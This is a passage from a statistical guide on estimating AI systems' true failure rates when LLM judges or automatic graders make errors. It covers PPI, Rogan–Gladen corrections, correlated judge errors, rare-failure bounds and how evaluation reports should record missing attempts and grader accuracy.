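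Suppose the experts now label a different calibration set of 400 more attempts, chosen at random from attempts of the same kind. They find 34 failures. The grader marks 40, of which 29 are real failures and 11 are false alarms. It therefore overstates the failure rate by 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the published 10% gives 8.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' own failure rate in the calibration set and uses the grader's verdicts to improve it:

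estimate = experts' rate + λ × (grader's rate on the main attempts − grader's rate on the calibration set)

If the grader marked a higher share of failures among the main attempts than in the calibration set, the main attempts probably have a higher real failure rate, so the estimate rises. The weight λ sets how much the grader's verdicts affect the estimate. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves the verdicts out. PPI++ uses the weight that minimises the estimate's variance, which is about 0.5 in this example.

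Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, looked for the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve in large samples. Their "efficient" estimator replaces each verdict with the estimated probability that the attempt really failed. In the calibration set, 29 of the 40 attempts that the grader marked as failures had really failed (72.5%), as had 5 of the 360 that it passed (1.4%). Averaging these probabilities over all the attempts again gives 8.5%. Chen and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as their estimator. They also proved that ordinary PPI is less precise, and that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the least precise of the methods they compared.

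Applying their variance formulas to the invented evaluation, with 940 graded attempts and the random calibration set of 400, gives these intervals:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.5% | 5.2% to 11.8% |
| Ordinary PPI | 8.5% | 5.8% to 11.2% |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | 8.5% | 6.4% to 10.6% |
| The 400 expert labels alone | 8.5% | 5.8% to 11.2% |

Ordinary PPI is no better here than using the expert labels alone. PPI++ gives the same precision as about 680 expert labels would without a grader, so the grader's verdicts improve precision as much as about 280 extra expert labels would.

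The differences can be much larger with a poor judge. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and fewer than 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for the efficient methods, 35 to 44 for ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. A win rate can only lie between 0% and 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost useless.

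### When the calibration set differs from the test set

PPI's advantage depends on a calibration set that represents the attempts under test. Expert labels are expensive, so evaluators often collect them once and reuse them, or add extra failures on purpose. The first calibration set in the example was 25% failures, compared with about 8.5% in the test. On that set, the grader marked 94 failures and the experts found 100, so the grader appears to understate the failure rate by 1.5 points. Ordinary PPI would therefore raise the published 10% to 11.5%, further from the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 8.5% with either calibration set.

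The methods differ because ordinary PPI assumes that the average gap between the grader's verdicts and the truth is the same in the calibration and test sets, whereas Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same. The average gap changes with the failure rate even if sensitivity and specificity do not. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where half of the test answers were correct and the share of correct answers in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased across that range.

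Evaluators who can label a random sample of the attempts they are testing should therefore use PPI++ or the efficient estimator. If they have to reuse old labels or seek out failures, Rogan–Gladen is safer but gives a wider interval.

No correction is safe if the calibration attempts are harder or easier to grade than the test attempts, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity will differ between the two sets. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. An automatic grader checked whether each response made an unsupported claim, and a language model supplied the reference labels. The grader caught 66% of the unsupported claims in a sample of 550 responses that deliberately included many difficult cases, and 97% in a balanced sample of 288 responses.

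Correcting the balanced sample's failure rate with the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the difficult sample would have made the estimate much less accurate. According to the reference labels, 43.1% of the balanced responses made unsupported claims, and the grader flagged 47.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the difficult sample's values gives 65.9%.

### When correction makes the estimate worse

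Correction removes bias but adds sampling error, and the added error can be larger than the bias. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that epidemiologists have known since at least 2003 that a rate corrected with the Rogan–Gladen estimator can be further from the true rate on average than the uncorrected one.

The invented evaluation is close to this point. If the true rate is 8.5%, the published rate has a bias of 1.5 points and a standard error of 1 point, for a typical error of about 1.8 points. The corrected rate has a typical error of 1.7 points, so using 400 expert labels barely reduces the error. With 100 labels in the same proportions, the corrected rate would have a typical error of 2.6 points, and the published rate would usually be closer to the truth. Evaluators should still report the corrected interval because, unlike the uncorrected one,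 it includes the uncertainty about the grader.

The Rogan–Gladen formula magnifies errors in the apparent rate more when the grader is worse. It divides them by its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that marks attempts as failures equally often whether or not they failed. With the example's J of 0.82, an error of 1 point becomes 1.2 points. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, J is 0.2 and the same error becomes 5 points. In simulations with a judge of that quality, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++, which gives little weight to a poor judge's labels and relies on the expert labels.

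Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives rules of thumb for PPI based on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The grader in the example has a ρ² of about 0.59. Arawjo's software does not compute statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

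Calibrating even a fairly good judge may not be worth the effort. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to measure the failure rate directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can grade an unlimited number of answers, their formula implies that the Rogan–Gladen method is more precise only when both figures exceed a threshold. That threshold is about 85% when half the answers are wrong and about 94% when 8.5% are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for the comparisons they studied, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

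The Rogan–Gladen formula can also give a negative failure rate, which is impossible. This happens whenever the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. In the invented evaluation, it would happen if the grader marked fewer than 3% of attempts as failures. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether models recommended items that were not in a shop's or website's catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the two accuracy figures was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. It is better to treat a negative estimate as a sign that the calibration set is too small or doesn't match the test than to replace it with zero, as evaluators sometimes do.

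*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations with customer-facing agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. For that batch, the formula gives a failure rate of zero if the judge's specificity is 100% and a negative rate if it is any lower. No correction can recover the true rate from such verdicts, and only the human review showed that the judge had missed any defects.

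### When the grader's errors differ between systems

Comparing two systems is riskier, because a grader may be more accurate on one system's output than on the other's. Suppose two systems both fail 8% of the time and the grader catches 85% of each one's failures. Its specificity is 97% for the first system and 94% for the second, perhaps because the second solves tasks in a less familiar way. The apparent failure rates are then 9.56% and 12.32%, a gap of 2.76 points, although the systems are equally reliable.

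Evaluators may try to save money by calibrating the grader on one system and using the result for both. With the Rogan–Gladen formula, this only divides the raw gap between the systems by J, so it can enlarge a misleading gap but cannot remove or reverse it. If they use the first system's calibration, for example, the 2.8-point gap grows to 3.4 points.

Fiedler found an extreme case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B failed fewer questions than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. Turned around into failure rates, the results were:

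| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 23.4% | 28.2% | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | 30.1% | 17.4% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | 75.6% | 42.3% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | 42.5% | 42.3% | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 19.4% | 33.5% | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

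(The estimates are medians from resampled data, so the leads don't always equal the difference between the two rates.)

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. Shared calibration more than doubled the error and appeared to rule out any other conclusion. Calibrating Rogan–Gladen on each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ identified the better model but greatly overstated its lead. The judge was too inaccurate for these corrections to work well, with a J of only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers.

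Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and not sharing calibration if the two values clearly differ. But a small calibration set can miss a harmful difference. In the example of the two equally reliable systems, 300 labelled successes from each would include about 9 false alarms for one and 18 for the other. The 95% interval for the difference in specificity, about −0.3 to 6.3 points, includes zero. In Fiedler's results on mathematics questions, the values of J did not clearly differ and the two models were only 0.3 points apart, but shared calibration with Mistral Large put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points.

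A grader with high overall accuracy can still have different error rates for the groups being compared. Crayton compared the same models' responses to different follow-up prompts, but the arithmetic is the same as for comparing different systems. In the balanced sample, the grader agreed with the reference labels on 92% of responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. With only 48 responses per prompt, a statistical test could not rule out chance as the cause of this spread.

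A larger check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. One follow-up prompt asked the model to reconsider its answer, and another expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The second prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points under the grader's labels but by only 2.3 points under the reference labels, with an interval for the smaller estimate that included zero. The grader overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8).

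Crayton also corrected another comparison, using a separate calibration for each prompt. The reference labels gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8), while the Rogan–Gladen correction gave 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). Labelling the same cases under both conditions was far more informative than correcting the grader's verdicts. Evaluators who mainly want to compare two systems may therefore do better to have experts label both systems' attempts at the same tasks.

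### Do judge models favour some systems?

Evaluators often worry that a judge model favours its own output or that of models from the same developer. Arawjo cites earlier studies that found judge models biased towards their own responses, as well as towards long or confident ones. A higher score alone doesn't prove favouritism, because the higher-scoring answers may be better. Evaluators need reference labels to check whether the judge passes more of one system's real failures or rejects fewer of its real successes.

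Fiedler's data don't show judges favoring models from their own family. On the biology questions, Gemma 4 31B rejected 25% of the correct answers from Gemma 3, an older model in its own family, but only 2.5% of those from Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, which is related to neither model, rejected 25% and 1.2%, respectively. Both judges rejected Gemma 3's correct answers far more often, so the cause is probably how that model writes out its reasoning. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since a model can reach the right answer through poor reasoning.

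The judge's errors also favoured different models in different subjects. On engineering questions, Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma 3's failures and 80% of Qwen 2.5's, which favoured Gemma 3. A calibration from one subject would therefore not have been safe to use for another, even with the same judge and models.

Other evidence is weaker. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4o-mini overestimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of its three rivals, even though the judge comes from OpenAI and Claude from Anthropic. Claude was always listed as the first model, so if the judge also read its answers first, it may have favoured the first answer rather than Claude. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its judge was stricter on recommendations from its own developer's model, but the comparison covered only 14 items and the difference was a single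 item.

These results are good evidence that a judge's error rates can depend on the system it grades, but weak evidence about which systems judges favour. A test suite can also favour a model that has memorised the original repair. Evaluators can't predict the direction of either bias from the developers' names, so they have to measure the grader's errors on each system.

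## Uncertain grader error and rare failures

The corrections so far used single values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Evaluators often know only a range for each, for example because the calibration set was small or came from a different system. They can still calculate the range of failure rates consistent with those ranges. If failures are very rare, or the grader reports none, even slight uncertainty about the grader can make its verdicts almost useless.

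### Correcting at the ends of each range

Suppose the grader in the invented evaluation has a sensitivity between 80% and 90% and a specificity between 95% and 99%. The evaluators apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the published 10% at each combination of extremes:

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 5.9% | 10.1% |

The failure rate among scored attempts is therefore between 5.9% and 11.4%. The corrected rate always decreases with sensitivity and increases with specificity, so the evaluators don't need to try the values in between.

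These rates correspond to about 55 and 107 failures among the 940 scored attempts. If all 60 missing attempts would have succeeded, the lower figure gives 55/1,000, or 5.5%. If they would all have failed, the higher figure gives 167/1,000, or 16.7%. Allowing for sampling error by replacing the published 10% with the ends of its 95% interval (8.1% and 11.9%) widens the range to about 3.4% to 19.0%.

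Before accounting for sampling error, the range is 11.2 percentage points wide. The missing attempts account for 6 points and the grader for the other 5.2, most of which comes from uncertainty about its specificity.

The missing attempts usually take the fewest resources to resolve. Rerunning all 60 takes about 6% of the resources used for the original evaluation, and a random sample may be enough. The earlier result of 10 to 14 failures from rerunning a sample of 30 narrows the overall range to 6.5%–12.1%.

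Narrowing the range for specificity takes more labelling. Experts have to label about 280 successes to estimate a specificity of 97% to within 2 points, and about 1,100 to estimate it to within 1 point, which is more successes than the invented evaluation contains. Labelling more failures is the least useful option, since even an exact value for the sensitivity would narrow the range by only about a point.

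Sometimes evaluators know only that a grader misses more failures than it falsely reports. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used a judge model to find state-aligned responses. Checks against human labels showed that the judge missed many of them but had a false alarm rate of at most 1.5%. The study therefore treats its measured rate of 10.91% as "at least 10.91%". This is reasonable if the judge missed more than about 12% of the state-aligned responses. If it missed fewer, false alarms at the 1.5% rate would outnumber the misses, and the true rate could be as low as 9.6%. The study also notes that the judge's errors affect comparisons between groups less than the rates themselves. If the judge misses the same share of state-aligned responses in two groups and such responses are rare, the ratio between the groups' rates stays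 approximately correct.

### Limiting how bad the judge can be

A range doesn't show which of its values is most likely. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use ranges for the judge's accuracy to produce a single estimate of the failure rate. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed verdicts most probable, considering only plausible values of sensitivity and specificity.

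The calculation combines a small random sample that has both human and judge verdicts with a large set that has judge verdicts only. With T for the true failure rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the method maximises:

a log(T × Se) + b log(T × (1 − Se)) + c log((1 − T) × (1 − Sp)) + d log((1 − T) × Sp) + F log(A) + P log(1 − A)

In the human-labelled sample, a is the number of failures that the judge caught, b the number it missed, c the number of false alarms and d the number of correct passes. In the large set, the judge flagged F attempts and passed P. The share of attempts that the judge is expected to flag is A = Se × T + (1 − Sp) × (1 − T).

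Shen and colleagues calculate the limits on sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from the human-labelled sample. They use 75% credible intervals, which have a 75% probability of containing the true value if every value was equally likely before seeing the labels. The random calibration set in the previous section had 29 caught failures, 5 missed ones, 11 false alarms and 355 correct passes. These counts give intervals of about 76% to 90% for sensitivity and about 95.7% to 97.8% for specificity.

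In this example, the limits make no difference. The grader marked 10% of attempts as failures in both the calibration set and the main evaluation, so the best-fitting values are those from the calibration set, and the estimated failure rate is again 8.5%. The limits matter when the grader marks a different share of attempts as failures in each set. If it had marked 15% of the main attempts as failures, the unconstrained method could have attributed part of the increase to a lower specificity than the experts' labels suggest. The limits restrict how much lower that specificity can be.

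On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe model responses, this method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best methods without limits, including PPI++. That is roughly as useful as 10% more human labels. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's accuracy separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

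However, wrong limits can cause a bias that more data won't remove. By design, each 75% interval has a one-in-four chance of missing the true value. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which evaluators fix the judge's accuracy at a single, slightly wrong value. When failures are rare, an error in the specificity biases the estimate far more than an equal error in the sensitivity, about 11 times as much at a failure rate of 8.5%. Their analysis does not cover limits calculated from the same labels that the method then uses for its estimate, although this worked well in their experiments.

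### Can several judges reveal their own errors?

All of these methods need some human labels or other outside evidence about the grader. An older approach tries to avoid this by comparing several graders. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when the correct entries are unknown.

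The method begins by guessing each correct answer, for example by majority vote. It estimates every observer's error rates from those guesses, then revises the guesses by giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. If applied to judge models, it would estimate both the failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity without any human labels.

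This method works only if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose three judges flag the same 94 of the 940 attempts and pass the rest. If their errors are independent, they are very unlikely to agree so completely unless all three are accurate, so the method would estimate a failure rate of about 10%. But if the judges share a blind spot, they might all have missed the same 100 failures. Their verdicts would be the same, but the true rate would be 194/940, or 20.6%.

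Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with every failure rate from 0% to 100%. The proof relies on the possibility that verdicts are unrelated to the truth, so that failures and successes receive the same mix of verdicts. The observed verdicts could then have occurred at any true failure rate. Adding judges or asking each one several times doesn't rule out this possibility. Assuming that failures receive at least as many flags as successes doesn't rule it out either, because the numbers could be equal.

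What does help is outside evidence that a judge's sensitivity is at least some value a and its specificity at least some value b. If the judge flags a share w of the attempts, the true rate must satisfy:

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ true rate ≤ w/a

The upper limit assumes that every flag is correct and the judge misses as many failures as a allows. The lower limit assumes that the judge misses no failures and raises as many false alarms as b allows. For the invented evaluation, minimums of 80% for a and 95% for b give a range of 5.3% to 12.5%. This is slightly wider than the range at the start of the section because here the judge's accuracy has no maximum.

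Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried this on 1,000 texts that three judge models had labelled as toxic or not. According to expert labels, 65% were toxic. Using each judge's measured accuracy as its minimum gives these ranges:

| Judge | Texts flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Possible share of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
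| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true share must lie within all three ranges, but GPT-4's range lies inside the other two, so the other judges don't narrow it further. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured accuracies widens the combined range to 46.8%–74.4%. If the evaluators had recorded only how many judges flagged each text, they could not have given GPT-4's verdicts more weight, and the range would have been 34.8%–73.1% before allowing for that uncertainty. Evaluators should therefore save each judge's verdict separately.

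In the same data, the judges' errors were far from independent. All three missed 14.2% of the toxic texts, whereas independent judges with the same sensitivities would all have missed only 4.5%. All three wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless texts, about 16 times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

### How much information a panel adds

More recent judge models also share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. To summarise the overlap, they calculated how many independent judges would give an equally precise average:

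effective number of judges = k/(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

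Choosing judges from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. Mixing strong and weak judges raised the effective number of independent judges but didn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. The majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones.

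Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even more overlap among nine judges from seven model families. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were checked against the majority answer of 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, against about 94% predicted for independent judges. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, since people also disagree about such questions.

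Kohli also tried combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene method and weighting them by accuracy, but this closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and predicted results. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, explain that a method that assumes judges make errors independently can count a shared mistake as strong evidence and assign high confidence to the wrong answer. They prove that this can persist no matter how many judges are added, even if each is better than chance. Their method models how the judges' votes depend on each other and did better on three real datasets, but it requires an assumption about the form of that dependence.

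Dependent errors can also make the difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant difference in 79% of repeated samples, compared with only 52% when each pair counted as one observation. Evaluators should therefore calculate sampling error from the number of attempts, not the number of votes. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes.

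### Why false alarms dominate when failures are rare

Even a low failure rate matters when many people use a system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make an unlikely event certain to happen eventually. A system that handles a million requests a day and fails on 0.1% of them will fail about 1,000 times a day.

Suppose evaluators run such a system 100,000 times and use a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The grader catches 90 of the 100 real failures, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 successes, or 999 runs. The apparent failure rate is 1,089/100,000, or 1.09%, which is about 11 times the true rate. Only about 8% of the reported failures are real.

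*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula for the apparent failure rate to convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the share of attempts the grader flags. If the system may fail at most 0.1% of the time, this grader may flag at most 1.089% of attempts. But it would flag 1% even if the system never failed, so the evaluators have to detect a difference of less than 0.09 percentage points. An error of 0.1 points in the specificity is enough to hide that difference. If the specificity were really 99.1%, a flagged share of 1.089% would mean a true rate of 0.21%. If it were 98.9%, the corrected rate would be negative.

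Estimating the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would require about 38,000 labelled successes. Having people check all 1,089 flagged attempts would take much less work. They would find the 90 real failures, so at least 0.09% of the attempts failed. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives the true rate of 0.1%. The sensitivity now matters more than the specificity, because if the grader caught only 60% of failures, the same 90 failures would mean a true rate of 0.15%.

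Checking the flags is practical only if there aren't too many. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) discusses a program that searches 100 billion web documents for text in a rare language. It finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in that language, but its false-alarm rate of 0.01% means it also collects 10 million in other languages.

### When the grader reports no failures

The true failure rate can be above zero even when no failures are observed. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − r)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n (the rule of three). For 3,000 attempts without a failure, the upper limit is 0.1%. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses a 10% chance instead, which gives a limit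 of 2.303/n, or 0.077% for 3,000 attempts.

The rule assumes that the grader would have caught any failure. If the grader catches only a fifth of them, evaluators have to divide the limit by its sensitivity:

upper limit ≈ 3/(n × sensitivity)

For 3,000 attempts and a sensitivity of 20%, this gives a limit of 0.5%. At that rate, about 15 attempts would fail, and the grader would have a 5% chance of missing them all. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the evaluators would need 15,000 attempts without a flag.

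Missing attempts can raise the limit even more. If the evaluators had planned 3,030 attempts and 30 were missing, the limit with a perfect grader would be about 1.1% instead of 0.1% in the worst case, where all 30 were failures. Imperfect specificity doesn't raise the limit, because false alarms would only make zero flags less likely. But a grader with 99% specificity should raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 attempts. If it raises none, its measured accuracy probably doesn't apply to these attempts.

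A small test may have almost no chance of producing a rare event. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which studied how models respond when a tool fails at random, calls this problem the "empty-tail artifact". At a failure rate of 0.1%, a group of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures. In the study's first analysis, none of the 90 groups at the three lowest failure rates contained a failure, so they provided no evidence about how models respond to rare failures.

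### A gate that missed 23 defects

*Catching One in Five* shows how misleading a result of zero can be. It examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, tested in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. A judge model scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. A separate automatic check, called the gate, decided whether the conversation passed.

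To measure how much this system missed, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's actions, such as changes to the customer's cart. The analyst recorded a problem only if it recurred in several conversations. In the first batch, people found nine such patterns and the gate had caught two of them, or 22%. With only nine patterns, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. Across several batches combined, the gate caught about 18%.

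This "one in five" is the share of recurring problems that the gate caught, not the share of failed conversations, so evaluators cannot safely use it as the sensitivity in the Rogan–Gladen formula. The study does so only as an illustration. If a gate flagged 10% of conversations, a sensitivity of about a fifth would imply a true failure rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the gate's specificity, which nobody had measured.

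The previous section's batch with 23 confirmed defects had 100 conversations. The gate flagged none of them because it did not use the judge model's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent broke down, gave no response or violated a fixed rule. Its result would therefore have been the same without the defects that the reviewers found.

No correction could recover these defects because the gate's verdicts contained no information about them. The rule of three also fails, because dividing by a sensitivity of zero gives no upper limit. The study reports an upper limit of 3.7% for zero flags in 100 conversations, but that figure limits how often the gate flags a conversation, not how often the agent makes a mistake.

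The judge model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. It had no category for such problems and marked 113 of them as faults in the brand's tone. The gate still passed all 220 conversations. A note doesn't confirm a defect, so these figures don't measure the judge's sensitivity, but they suggest that connecting its findings to the gate would help more than replacing the judge.

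The exact figures may not apply to other systems. All the conversations involved one agent, and the test included an unusually large share of situations where mistakes develop over several messages. The gate was especially bad at catching these mistakes. The human reviewers also missed some defects. When two people independently checked 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged.

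### Grading a sample of the passes

People can grade a random sample of the attempts that the grader passed. This works even if the grader flags nothing, because the sample then estimates the failure rate directly. If 20% of the ordering agent's conversations were defective, a random sample of 200 would estimate that rate to within about 5.5 percentage points.

In the invented evaluation, suppose experts check all 94 flagged attempts and find 74 real failures. They also check 200 of the 846 passed attempts and find 2 failures. This suggests that the grader missed about 8 failures among all the passes, with a 95% interval of 2 to 30. The failure rate among scored attempts is then about 8.8%, with a range of 8.1% to 11.1%. This range is 3 points wide, compared with 5.5 for the corner calculation. The method requires 294 expert verdicts but no estimate of sensitivity or specificity.

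Checking passed attempts takes much more time when failures are rare. If people check 200 passed attempts and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the share of passes that really failed. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 checks with no failures found. At ten minutes each, 200 checks take about 33 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours.

Evaluators can reduce this work by checking a larger share of the attempts that look suspicious than of the rest. For the ordering agent, they could review all 125 conversations with a note about a suspected bug and a random sample of the other 95. They would then have to weight each group by its size, so that the extra checks on suspicious conversations don't inflate the failure rate. They still need the random sample because only it can reveal failures nobody suspected.

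## What an evaluation report should record

Readers can bound or correct a failure rate using a short record with one part on the attempts and another on the grader.

### Accounting for every attempt

Clinical researchers have a standard flow chart for showing what happened to everyone in a trial. It is part of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a guideline first published in 1996 and revised in 2025. The top of the chart gives the number of people the researchers considered and the number they excluded, with reasons. The chart then splits into a column for each treatment group, which shows how many patients were assigned the treatment, how many received it, how many left early and how many were included in the final analysis. Readers can subtract each number from the one above it to see whether anyone is missing without an explanation.

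The same chart works for an AI evaluation with a column for each system. Here it is for systems A and B in the invented evaluation, with a cause now assigned to each of the 60 attempts that each system lost:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never started | 12 | 50 |
| **Started** | 988 | 950 |
| Stopped by a model-service error | 20 | 6 |
| Ran out of time through the agent's own actions | 20 | 2 |
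| **Finished** | 948 | 942 |
| No verdict from the grader | 8 | 2 |
| **Scored** | 940 | 940 |
| Marked as failures | 94 | 122 |

Coverage is 94% for both systems, but the missing attempts may affect them differently because they were lost for different reasons. Most of B's missing attempts never started, so B's behaviour can't have caused them to go missing. A third of A's missing attempts ran out of time because of what the agent did, and many evaluators would count those as failures. The attempts without a verdict are the easiest to recover, because the evaluators can grade the finished work again without rerunning the system.

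The causes also let evaluators calculate the failure rate under each rule that they could reasonably defend:

| How missing attempts count | System A | System B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10.0% | 13.0% | 3.0 |
| Agent's own time-outs count as failures, the rest left out | 11.9% | 13.2% | 1.3 |
| All count as failures | 15.4% | 18.2% | 2.8 |
| All count as successes | 9.4% | 12.2% | 2.8 |

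A stays ahead under every rule, but counting the time-outs as failures cuts its lead by more than half. A reader could not learn this from the two coverage figures alone.

AI evaluations need two additions to the clinical chart. Because evaluators can rerun attempts, the chart should give the number of reruns, along with the reason and original outcome for each. It should also list any tasks the evaluators withdrew before the planned attempts began. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, so the other 23 would have appeared at the top of the chart.

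An evaluation report should state the rules for exclusions and reruns and the date the evaluators set them. Suppose the evaluators decided on 2 March to leave out attempts without a verdict and to rerun none. They started testing on 9 March, and on 20 March they added the calculation that counts time-outs as failures. Readers can see from these dates that the 10.0% follows the original plan and that the evaluators calculated the 11.9% after seeing results. The later figure may still be more useful, but readers have reason to ask why the evaluators added it.

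### Recording the grader's mistakes

The second part of the record describes the grader and the evidence about its accuracy. For system A, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grader | A judge model, with its exact version and the dates of use |
| Instructions | The full prompt, version 3 |
| Reference | Two experts who worked independently and did not see the grader's verdicts; they disagreed on 12 attempts, and a third expert decided |
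| Calibration set | 400 of A's attempts from an earlier run, with extra failures added on purpose |
| Real failures | 85 caught, 15 missed |
| Real successes | 291 passed, 9 false alarms |
| Short tasks | 38 of 40 failures caught, 2 false alarms among 150 successes |
| Long tasks | 47 of 60 failures caught, 7 false alarms among 150 successes |
| No verdict | 8 of 948 finished attempts |

If the grader is a test suite, the report should record the tests instead of a prompt. When a model does the grading, the report should record its version and the dates it was used, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name, and the new model may make different mistakes.

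Counts are more useful than percentages because they also show how precise the percentages are. The grader passed 291 of 300 real successes, a specificity of 97% with a 95% interval of 94.4% to 98.4%. If it had passed 97 of 100, the specificity would still be 97%, but the interval would run from 91.5% to 99.0%. At a specificity of 91.5%, false alarms alone could account for most of the 94 reported failures.

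Readers also need to know how the evaluators chose the labelled attempts. These attempts form the calibration set, which contains a much larger share of failures than the test does, so the Rogan–Gladen correction is suitable but ordinary prediction-powered inference is not.

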